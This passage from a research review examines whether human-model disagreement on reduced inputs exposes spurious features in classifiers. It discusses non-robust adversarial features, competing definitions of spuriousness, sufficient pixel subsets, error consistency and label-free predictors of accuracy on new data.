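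| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed people with TCAV rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for uninformed people, which may be slightly too harsh. Uninformed people who used SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated both the same. But their rating of 3 for the spurious model is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might still use a classifier that its reviewers were unsure about.

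*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious features, and proposes a score for comparing these methods. But even if the explanations of spurious and normal models differ measurably, people still have to notice the difference and understand what it means. A reviewer usually has only one model, with no normal version to compare it with.

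### A failed prediction and a named cue

People can fail to predict a model for many reasons other than a spurious feature. The explanation may leave out what they need, as "bittersweet" did. The model may answer inconsistently, or people may not know the factual assumptions behind its answers. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a reader must also know the weight it assigns to a dollar bill. A wrong prediction here would be no evidence of whether the model compares weights sensibly.

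Human-model disagreement on a remnant has the same weakness, because people baffled by the remnant haven't identified anything wrong with the model. A tester can check a specific claim, such as "it ignores the name of the team" or "it looks for snow", by changing the name or the background.

In a good example from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B misread the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said that it returned a number from 2 to 9. The investigating agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled the model, so it renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the calculation. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the new ones.

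The names are a spurious feature in the sense used here. Programmers usually choose names that describe what their code does, so the names are a useful guide in most training examples, but they don't affect the calculation. Unlike a failed prediction, the experiment identified the wrong cue, showed that the model relied on it in a complete prompt, and showed what kind of new code would cause errors.

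A named cue still needs such a check, since a tag can be highlighted for a model that doesn't use it. Karvonen and colleagues don't assume the agent's written explanations are true, and score predictions only against the measured effects of edits. They also gave a predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behavior, but one tool's output explicitly connected them as cause and effect in only 0.6 percent of cases where the edit changed the behavior.

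Predicting a model successfully doesn't show that its evidence is sound either. The wolf classifier relied almost completely on snow, so anyone who knew this could predict it very easily. Explanations that revealed this would help people predict the classifier more accurately, giving a high simulatability gain, but the classifier would still rely on snow.

People can predict a model well even if they misunderstand how it works. A student who believed the classifier recognized wolves by their faces would have predicted eight of its ten answers correctly, because in those eight pictures the wolves were on snow and the huskies were not. The student could have discovered the mistake only from the other two pictures, which showed a wolf without snow and a husky on snow.

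## Is a feature that people cannot use always spurious?

The warning assumes that a feature probably has no reliable link to the label if people can't get the label from it. But some patterns that people can't see predict labels well on new examples, and some cues that seem sensible to people stop working. Researchers have documented all four combinations:

| | Predicts the label on new examples | Fails on new examples |
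|---|---|---|
| People can use it | The edges and colors of a recognizable object | Sand as a sign of a camel instead of a cow |
| People cannot use it | Faint patterns that many networks respond to | Faint patterns that fool only one network |

### Patterns that only networks can see

The best evidence for useful but invisible features comes from research on adversarial examples. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the alterations often work by changing patterns that predict the label.

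Suppose a network has to tell cats (y = 1) from dogs (y = −1), and a feature f gives each picture x a score. The feature is useful if its score tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst small change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

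For example, ear shape might score 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while a faint texture averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. The texture is useful but non-robust, because an attacker who can move either score by 0.3 can lower its average for cats to −0.2, which indicates a dog. The same attack leaves the ear-shape score at 0.7 or higher for cats and −0.7 or lower for dogs.

To find out whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled:

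1. Take a CIFAR-10 photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network answers "cat".
3. Label the altered picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

With target classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3 percent of the ordinary photographs correctly. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong target, so all dogs, for example, were labeled "cat". A person who learned from those examples would get every ordinary photograph wrong. The network classified 43.7 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent after normal training.

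Several replies examined what the network had learned. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also added faint traces of visible features. Random labels initially have no link to ear shape, but nudging every picture toward its new label creates a weak link. Goh trained a simple classifier on ten features known to be robust. It scored 23.5 percent after training on the pictures with random targets, so visible features explain part of that result. With fixed targets it scored 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, so visible features don't explain the 43.7 percent.

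Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered pictures with only wrong labels, and it still did well on the original test set. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explain how this could happen. If a mediocre model labels a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background, a new model trained on its labels can learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true in this dataset. A model can therefore learn a feature as visible as a green background from labels that look absurd to people.

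*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other invisible patterns are useless. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These alterations rarely fooled new networks, and a network trained on the altered pictures classified only 2.5 to 2.8 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. The same experiment with the usual kind of alteration gave 23.7 to 33.2 percent.

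People can't see either kind of pattern, but other networks respond to the two kinds differently. The sparse pixels from CIFAR-10 seem closer to Nakkiran's patterns in this respect, since a second ResNet18 classified only about a quarter of them correctly.

Whether non-robust features are useful may also depend on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one set of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways, three of which don't use labels until a final step. Then they divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

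Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one style of training. That seems fair, but they extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which may have favored that style. The ratios also show what different methods can learn from a pattern, not whether the pattern keeps predicting the label.

Some of these patterns may not be completely "invisible" to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are linked to meaningful ones from those that are accidents of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them. People who can't say what a piece of minimal evidence shows may therefore still have some idea how a model will label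 it.

The main limitation of the original experiment is that its test photographs came from the same source as its training photographs. The experiment shows that patterns people can't see predict the labels of CIFAR-10 test photographs, but not that they would still predict labels if the photographs were taken with a different camera or collected in a different way.

### Where the labels come from

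People labeled the CIFAR-10 photographs by looking at them, so a pattern that nobody can see can't have been the reason for a label. At best, it correlates with something visible. But medical labels can come from a biopsy or from what later happens to the patient, and a disease might leave traces that no radiologist has learned to see in a scan.

Suppose a network found such a trace and diagnosed the disease from that part of the scan alone. Radiologists would be baffled, and their disagreement with the network would count as a warning sign, even though the network might have made a medical discovery. Bell and Wang note a similar conflict between wanting models to use the same evidence as people and wanting them to diagnose better than people.

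Disagreement would also be a warning in a real case that Bell and Wang describe. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had learned to use a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image. The token's position varies slightly between hospitals, which helped the network predict how common the disease was. Radiologists can see the token but couldn't diagnose pneumonia from it.

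The hypothetical trace and the real token would confuse radiologists equally. Telling them apart would require moving the token or testing the network at a hospital that places it differently.

### Cues that people share

When people would use the same bad cue as the model, they agree with it, so there is no disagreement to reveal the problem. Blue sky is one such cue, and it may have helped Carter and colleagues' volunteers when they saw only sparse pixels. A network that recognized airplanes by the sky would miss one in a hangar, but people who saw only the blue pixels might well guess "airplane" too.

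The answers people can choose from affect whether they appear to use a feature. If they have to choose between "cow" and "camel", with no "cannot tell" option, they will probably say "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, just like a classifier that fails on cows in the desert.

Demographic cues can work the same way. Bell and Wang describe CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 95 percent of the people with blond hair are women. Models trained on it to recognize hair color tend to use gender as well. Someone shown a man with his hair masked might also guess "not blond". In online comments, abuse often targets minorities, and detectors of abusive language have learned to rate neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. A person who saw only one of these words from a comment might also guess that the comment was toxic, because they know how often such comments are hostile.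 These studies didn't test people on masked inputs, so it is uncertain how often people would agree with the models.

A similar problem appears in text. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai et al., 2023) used input reduction to find words that trigger a particular answer, then tested the model on new data containing those words. One RoBERTa model was trained on tweet sentiment and tested on Amazon reviews. Another was trained on inference with MNLI and tested on ANLI, a harder dataset designed to make models fail. The second column of numbers compares F1 on new examples containing the word with F1 on all new examples. The last column is a judgment about the words, since the study had no human readers.

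| Word and answer | Correct when giving this answer, familiar data (%) | Change in F1, new data | Could people guess the answer from the word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "worst", negative | 81.7 | −25.4 | Yes |
| "Perfect", positive | 88.6 | −12.9 | Yes |
| "not", contradiction | 94.5 | −55.6 | No |
| "soon", neutral | 100.0 | −6.5 | No |

A test based on disagreement would flag "soon" but not "worst", although the drop in F1 for "worst" was four times as large. Haraguchi and colleagues think the model often detected only one side of mixed reviews, such as those that complain about the wrapping but praise the product. They chose these words as examples, so we can't tell from the table how often people's judgment would be misleading. F1 may also have fallen partly because reviews containing "worst" have a different mix of labels.

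### Three other definitions of "spurious"

Whether a feature that people cannot use is spurious depends on the definition. Researchers variously consider whether people would use the feature, whether it affects the label, whether it predicts the label reliably, and whether the designer wanted the model to use it.

On the causal view, a feature is spurious if it predicts the label but changing it would leave the correct label the same. Grass is a spurious feature for identifying cows because a cow on a beach is still a cow. The invisible patterns in CIFAR-10 are spurious too, because a picture of a dog still shows a dog after the patterns are altered.

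So far, this report has used the second view, which judges a feature by whether its link to the label is stable. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe exposing unstable links by dividing the data into groups by label and feature and checking the group where the model does worst. Suppose a test set has 95 cows on grass and 5 on sand, and a model labels every animal on grass "cow" and every animal on sand "camel". It gets 95 percent of the cows right overall, but none of the cows on sand.

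The two views often agree. *Informativeness and Invariance* gives a reason: a new setting usually changes how often things occur together, but rarely what words mean. Reviewers elsewhere may dislike pizza, for example, but they will still use "amazing" as praise.

On the third view, whether a feature is spurious depends on the designer's purpose. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a man holding a fish, labeled "tench". The man is irrelevant to naming the fish but relevant to describing the scene. Purpose can also conflict with stability. Most nurses are women, so the link between being a nurse and being a woman is stable, but the designer of an image generator may not want every nurse it draws to be a woman.

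### Is every single word an artifact?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter position on language. They argue that "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious". A film review that contains "amazing" is probably positive, but the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negative review, and a competent reader would look at the context. In a dataset that tests understanding, they say, no single word should predict the label. With two labels, this means

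p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ.

Real datasets don't meet this condition because of how people write and select examples. Suppose "amazing" would appear in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, but whoever collects them discards half of the negative ones. Then 100 of the remaining 150 are positive. In general, if the collector discards a share r of the negative reviews, the proportion of positive ones is

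p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r).

Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't remove this bias. It only makes it easier to detect. If a word appears n times and a proportion p̂ of those examples have a certain label, Gardner and colleagues measure the deviation from an even split by

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

A word with p̂ = 0.52 has a z of 0.4 after 100 appearances and 8 after 40,000. In SNLI, where the expected proportion is one third, the method found a very large number of such words, including "for" and "to" among neutral pairs. Models seem to use these slight correlations, at least when the input is extremely reduced. When a model trained on SNLI was given only a single word, its average confidence in a label was 8 to 15 points higher for words strongly correlated with that label than for weakly correlated ones.

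*Informativeness and Invariance* responds with the example "The pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label, and Gardner and colleagues treat the two correlations alike. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" doesn't.

Joshi, Pan and He turn this difference into two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if a different word took this one's place. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into an example with another label would produce this label. Here is the sentence on both views, assuming that all three words predict a positive label in the data:

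| Word | Gardner and colleagues | If the word changes | Joshi, Pan and He |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | Artifact | "The movie was amazing" is still positive | Irrelevant, so ignore it |
| was | Artifact | "The pizza wasn't amazing" is no longer positive | Can be necessary, so use it with the other words |
| amazing | Artifact | "The pizza was greasy" is negative | Necessary, so use it with the other words |

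The probability of necessity for "was" depends on which word replaces it, since "is" would leave the label unchanged. None of the three words is sufficient in every context. Joshi, Pan and He define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, and they admit that this definition could make every word spurious to some degree. So they partly agree with Gardner and colleagues about the term "spurious", but they disagree that all such words should be treated alike.

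A perfectly balanced dataset shows why the distinction matters. Suppose it contains equal numbers of four kinds of review:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The pizza was great | Positive |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't great | Negative |

"Great" and "was" each appear in one positive and one negative sentence. No single word predicts the label, as Gardner and colleagues want, but changing either the verb or the adjective reverses it. A word that doesn't predict the label by itself can therefore still be essential to it. *Informativeness and Invariance* adds that ordinary writing will almost never be this balanced, so deciding which correlations are harmful requires some knowledge of the subject.

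The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews, but they object to it in data meant to test whether a machine understands language. Even in such data, it is hard to decide which features to count as spurious. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that a model able to exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of words, so these should count as spurious too. Taken far enough, that argument would also include phrases such as "not good", which a reader has to understand.

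The two kinds of feature also need different tests. A tester can check whether a model relies on "pizza" by replacing the word and seeing whether the answer stays the same. Replacing "not" should often change the answer, so the tester has to keep the word and change the rest of the sentence, which may introduce other difficulties. Joshi, Pan and He found that RoBERTa correctly rejected 93.6 percent of MNLI hypotheses that shared most of their words with the premise but didn't follow from it. It rejected 56.2 percent of such hypotheses in HANS, which uses less familiar grammar. The model's apparent reliance on shared words therefore depended heavily on the test sentences.

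### What disagreement measures

Human-model disagreement measures whether a feature is spurious in the sense that people would not use it, which is the least common of the four informal definitions in Bell and Wang's review. It measures this only narrowly, because people see the feature without its context. In Joshi, Pan and He's terms, people's answers are closest to a rough estimate of the feature's sufficiency. They don't estimate its necessity, because people don't see what happens when the feature changes.

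The other definitions give different results for the same features:

| Feature | Can people guess the label from it alone? | Does changing it change the correct label? | Does it predict the label on new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand behind a camel | Often, if the only other choice is a cow | No | Not if there are cows in the desert |
| Metal token in an X-ray | No | No | Not if technicians place it differently |
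| "Amazing" in a review | Yes | Often | Usually |
| "Not" in a hypothesis | No | Often | Only with the rest of the sentence |
| Useful invisible pattern in CIFAR-10 | No | No | Yes, on photographs from the same source |

People cannot use the token, the word "not" or the invisible pattern on its own, but a developer should respond to each differently. The developer should remove the token. The model needs "not", but has to learn how it combines with other words. Whether to keep the invisible pattern depends on where the model will be used and whether anyone might tamper with the pictures.

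The result also depends on who takes part. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research has used participants from Western, educated and wealthy societies, and that some findings about visual perception differ considerably elsewhere. Training matters too. A radiologist may see important evidence in an X-ray shadow that means nothing to a crowd worker, so the same model could seem to rely on a spurious feature if crowd workers judge it and on sound evidence if radiologists do.

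## Does disagreement predict failure on new data?

Human-model disagreement is a useful warning if it is higher for models that later lose more accuracy on new data, even if it doesn't exactly match any definition of "spurious". To test this, researchers would first measure how much many models disagree with humans on stripped inputs, then test the same models on data in which a spurious link no longer holds. No published study appears to have done both. The nearest evidence relates accuracy to the size of sufficient input subsets, or human-like errors to robustness.

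### Do networks need more pixels when they are right?

Carter and colleagues use the size of a sufficient subset as a proxy for human judgment. Volunteers named more images correctly when shown more pixels, so a network with larger subsets presumably relies less on patterns that are meaningless to people.

For all three CIFAR-10 networks, the subsets were larger for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones at every confidence threshold. The same was true for a sample of 2,000 images from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The networks were less confident about the images they got wrong, but that can't explain why those images had smaller subsets, because a less confident network normally needs more of an image to reach a given threshold.

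It is less clear that the larger subsets made more sense to people. The volunteers' accuracy was close to chance when they saw 5 percent of the pixels, and most subsets are smaller than that, so a subset of 3 percent may baffle people as much as one of 2 percent. The volunteers also saw only images that the networks had classified correctly, so nobody knows how people would do on the subsets that the networks relied on when they misclassified images.

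Small subsets could also result from the mistake itself. Suppose a photograph of an airplane has a few pixels that strongly suggest "ship" and many that weakly suggest "airplane", and the network wrongly answers "ship". Backward selection masks the airplane pixels first, because that raises confidence in "ship", and a handful of ship pixels is then enough to keep the network confident. When the network is right, the evidence may be spread more evenly over the image, so the search has to keep more pixels. Even a network with sensible features could therefore have smaller subsets for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

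Even if subset size flags doubtful predictions, a developer can't use it to decide which of two models to trust. Carter and colleagues draw no conclusions about differences between models because confidence thresholds aren't comparable across networks, and their results from three networks wouldn't support any. VGG16 had the smallest subsets, but it also lost the least accuracy on corrupted images, 19.6 points compared with 20.1 for ResNet18 and 23.1 for ResNet20. Carter and colleagues found meaningless subsets even in a network trained to resist adversarial examples and in a vision transformer, a type of model that others had found more robust than older designs.

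### Ensembles and missing pixels

Carter and colleagues deliberately changed subset size in two ways. They first combined networks into an ensemble, which averages its members' scores for each class. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks had larger subsets than its members and was more accurate, with 96.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and 77.0 percent on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 95.2 and 75.1 percent for single networks. They suggest that both differences arise because each member responds to different patterns, so the ensemble needs several patterns at once before it is confident.

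But averaging can enlarge subsets even if every member relies on nonsense. Suppose a few pixels give one network a score of 10 for "ship" and 0 for the other nine classes. By the usual formula, its confidence is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 9), or more than 99.9 percent. If the other four networks don't respond to those pixels, the average score for "ship" is 2, and the ensemble's confidence is

e² / (e² + 9) ≈ 0.45.

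To reach 99 percent, the search has to add pixels that raise the other members' confidence, so the subset grows even though no network has changed what it uses.

The gain in accuracy has another possible explanation. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) distinguishes image features associated with one wrong class, as the sea is with ships, from features weakly associated with several classes. It argues that ensembles help with the weakly associated features. If all five members have learned that sea means "ship", averaging their scores won't correct the mistake.

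The second change was input dropout, which randomly blanks a fifth of the pixels and which also made subsets grow. The table shows its effect on accuracy, in percent, on three test sets. CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 new photographs that other researchers gathered in much the same way as the originals.

| Network | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
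| ResNet20 | Ordinary | 92.5 | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| | Input dropout | 91.0 | 75.5 | 81.9 |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 95.2 | 75.1 | 88.9 |
| | Input dropout | 94.2 | 80.4 | 86.3 |
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 93.7 | 74.1 | 86.2 |
| | Input dropout | 91.1 | 80.4 | 81.0 |

Dropout raised accuracy on corrupted images by 5 to 6 points but lowered it on the new photographs by 2 to 5 points, in each case by more than on the original test set. If larger subsets meant that a network would perform better on new data in general, accuracy should have risen on both the corrupted images and the new photographs.

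A simpler explanation fits both results. Blanking out random pixels is a kind of corruption, so these networks had trained on something like the noise in CIFAR-10-C. That training also helped them handle missing pixels, which backward selection produces, so it could change the size of their subsets directly. On clean new photographs, the training didn't help, and a fifth of each image was missing.

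CIFAR-10-C is also a poor test of reliance on spurious features, because corrupting an image rarely breaks the correlation between a spurious feature and the label. A ship in a blurred photograph is still on the sea, so a network that relies on the sea may do well as long as it can still detect blue water. Accuracy can fall on corrupted images because they are hard to see, whatever features a network uses.

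### How can 5 percent of a corrupted image be enough?

The sparse patterns also seem robust. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the 5 percent of pixels that backward selection kept. On corrupted images reduced in the same way, a new ResNet18 got 75.3 percent right, compared with 75.1 percent for ordinary networks that saw the whole corrupted image.

Label leakage could produce this match. Suppose the original network gets 75 of 100 corrupted images right. In the other 25, the search keeps pixels that support the network's wrong answer. If the new network has learned to read the original network's prediction from the selected pixels, it will copy all 100 answers, right and wrong, and its accuracy will also be 75 percent. Both figures would then measure how well the original network classifies whole corrupted images.

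Results for other designs fit this explanation. As on uncorrupted images, a network's accuracy on selected pixels is close to that of the network that selected them. ResNet20 was right on 69.4 percent of whole corrupted images, but new ResNet20 networks given only the 5 percent of pixels that a ResNet18 had selected scored 75.1 percent, the same as ResNet18's accuracy. VGG16's accuracy fell from 74.1 percent on whole images to 70.4 percent on pixels that a ResNet20 had selected.

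Choosing pixels at random leaks no information about the label, so random pixels are a fairer test of whether sparse signals still work when the data shifts. ResNet18 networks trained on a random 5 percent of pixels had 51.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 45.2 percent on the corrupted version, and 39.5 percent on the new photographs. Networks that saw whole images lost 6 points on the new photographs, about half as much. This is weak evidence that signals learned from sparse pixels transfer less well. However, the larger drop could also arise because networks that are right only half the time probably have many borderline cases, which even a slight change could turn into mistakes.

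### Average accuracy can hide the failure

Whether disagreement predicts failure also depends on how researchers measure failure. The obvious measure is average accuracy on a new dataset, but ordinary accuracy often predicts this well without any help from people. When researchers plot many models, those that score higher on familiar data usually score higher on new data too. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, give the usual definition, which requires that for every model f

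|Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(new accuracy of f)| ≤ ε,

where a is the same for all models and ε is small. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the top of the scale, turning 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into 1 and 98 percent into about 2, so that a small gain near 100 percent counts as much as a larger gain lower down.

This pattern doesn't imply that harmful spurious features are rare, although some researchers have read it that way. In a made-up example, one network finds cows by their shape, and another uses both shape and grass. The familiar test pictures all show cows on grass, while the new data contain 80 cows on grass and 20 on beaches.

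| | Familiar test | New, on grass | New, on beaches | New, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 85% | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Shape and grass | 95% | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86% |

The network that uses grass does better on the familiar test and slightly better on the new data overall. It does worse on beaches, which the average doesn't show.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for such hidden groups in real benchmarks. They trained several hundred to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new examples each model got right. They then used a program to select a fixed number of examples that minimized the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the selected examples. They checked the result on models not used in the selection.

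In one experiment, 1,800 models learned from chest X-rays in four collections and then classified 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the familiar collections and its accuracy on the new one was 0.86 across all the new X-rays, but −0.60 on a selected set of 55,000, or 77 percent of them. On that set, models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse. For the wildlife cameras mentioned at the start, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 pictures from a new site, but −0.77 on 1,000 of them. In PACS, which tests models on sketches, the correlation clearly reversed on only about 250 of 3,929 pictures.

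A search for negative correlations will tend to find them, so the reversal needs checking. Random selections of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the program selected X-rays using some model designs and tested them on others.

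Spurious features are a natural explanation, but differences in labeling could also produce this pattern. If two hospitals label borderline X-rays differently, a model that has learned the first hospital's practice very well will appear to make more mistakes at the second. Salaudeen and colleagues could only partly describe their X-ray group, for example as having more of certain conditions around the lungs. They add that many predictive features may be impossible to describe in words. The pattern also didn't appear in vision-language models without task-specific training, which they say may be because those models were familiar with both datasets or with neither.

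If these hidden groups are common, a study could miss a real link between disagreement and failure, because models that rely on grass score well on average. It could also find a link that only reflects general ability, because better models might both agree with people more and score higher everywhere. To avoid these errors, a study should predict each model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data, then test whether disagreement explains the remaining differences. It should also repeat this analysis separately for the groups in which a suspected spurious correlation does not hold.

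### Do models with human-like errors fail less?

A larger body of research compares people and models on distorted images in which much of the information is still visible. Its main measure is error consistency, which is how often a person and a model are both right or both wrong, corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If a person and a model are each right 80 percent of the time, independent errors would make them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of images. If they agree on 84 percent, κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

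This measure doesn't work for the remnants in earlier experiments, because the search kept only those the model got right. The model therefore scores 100 percent on them. If people score 19 percent, observed and expected agreement are both 19 percent, so κ is 0. It would also be 0 for any other human score below 100 percent. Researchers have to use confidence instead, or test the model on remnants it might get wrong.

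Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared human and machine errors on 65 kinds and degrees of distortion, such as blur, noise and low contrast. Amounts of blur and noise can't be compared directly, so they ranked the conditions by how far human accuracy fell. They then sorted them into four groups: nearly normal images and images with moderate, severe or extreme distortion.

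With moderate distortion, convolutional networks, the older type of image network, made more human-like errors than vision transformers. With severe distortion, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' agreement with people dropped almost to zero in some conditions. Models that combine vision and language did well at both levels of distortion. No model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

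Agreement on mildly distorted images doesn't guarantee agreement on badly distorted ones, which is discouraging for a test meant to predict behavior on new data. Agreement also didn't always increase with accuracy. The transformers made the least human-like errors, even though they were often at least as accurate as other models on moderately distorted images.

Xu and colleagues left extreme distortion out of the comparison because people could only guess at that level, and their errors no longer had anything in common. Many stripped inputs also leave people close to guessing. When people can't make out an image, we can learn almost nothing about how a model differs from them by studying their particular wrong answers, but it is still informative that the model is confident and they aren't.

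Three studies relate human-like behavior to some form of robustness across many models:

| Study | Models | Human-like behavior | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contour integration | 50 | Better with line fragments than with dots | Corrupted ImageNet photographs | Correlation of 0.67 |
| Brain-Score models | 118 | Average over tests of human behavior | Adversarial examples | Explains at most 7.1 percent of the variation |
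| Robust classifiers | 17 | Agreement with people's judgments of 1,008 images | Ranking by adversarial robustness | No sign of a link |

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* is the closest existing study to the central test, because it scored models on inputs with parts missing and then measured their accuracy on altered photographs. People recognize an object more easily from short lines that follow its outline than from dots in the same places. The study calls this advantage integration bias, so a model that gets 60 percent right with lines and 50 percent with dots has a bias of 10 points. Among 50 models, those with a larger bias were more accurate on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs.

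The correlation is fairly strong, but training data could explain much of it. Across all 1,038 models, integration bias correlated at 0.59 with the number of training images, and models that learn from more images are likely to handle corrupted images better for other reasons. Separating these effects would require comparing models with equal amounts of training data and equal ordinary accuracy. The study also measured an ability that people have and many models lack, not confidence in fragments that people can't recognize. Blurring or adding noise to a photograph, as with CIFAR-10-C, also usually leaves its background in place.

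*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 models and found a weak link between average human-like behavior and resistance to the mildest attack, but no significant link for two stronger attacks. Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the average did, mainly those involving shape and texture, such as showing a model a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. This suggests that specific tests are more useful than a general measure of similarity to people, although with 106 tests, some strong correlations could be due to chance.

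The last row of the table is from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). This comparison included 17 models, all among the most robust available, so it can't rule out a difference between robust and ordinary models. Even these models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

Another way to study the link is to train models to be more human-like. Hou (2026), in *HumanDec*, trained four vision-language models on people's answers to distorted images, including their mistakes, and trained copies of the same models on the correct labels. Hou then tested each model on a kind of distortion missing from its training data. Correct labels produced the more accurate model in 22 of 36 comparisons, human answers did so in 2, and the rest were unclear. In a separate experiment with new images and new people, the models trained on human answers were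 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more likely to make the same specific mistake as a person. Training on human answers therefore made the models' errors slightly more human-like without improving their accuracy. Similarly, one method of training on human rationales raised agreement without improving accuracy on new data.

None of these experiments tests models on data where a known spurious correlation no longer holds. Together they cast doubt on the general rule that human-like models are more robust, but they leave open whether a remnant that baffles people can reveal a particular spurious feature.

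### Predictors that need no people

Even if disagreement with people did predict failure, measures that need no human judges might predict it just as well. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such measures, which predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 new datasets. One measure counts how often a model gives the same answer as other models. The reasoning is that independent models rarely make the same mistake, so frequent agreement suggests they are right.

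Yu and colleagues scored each method by its rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a completely reversed one gives −1. The table shows four of the methods. NICO++ changes the backgrounds of photographs, and the last three columns use only the group of images for which a spurious feature points the wrong way.

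| Method | CIFAR-10-C | NICO++ | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.53 |
| Share of confident answers | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Same answer after small changes to the image | 0.82 | 0.93 | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.79 |
| Distance between predicted classes inside the model | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

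On corrupted images, agreement between models already ranks the models almost perfectly, so human judgments could add hardly anything. A study that tests human-model disagreement only on CIFAR-10-C would therefore test it where it isn't needed.

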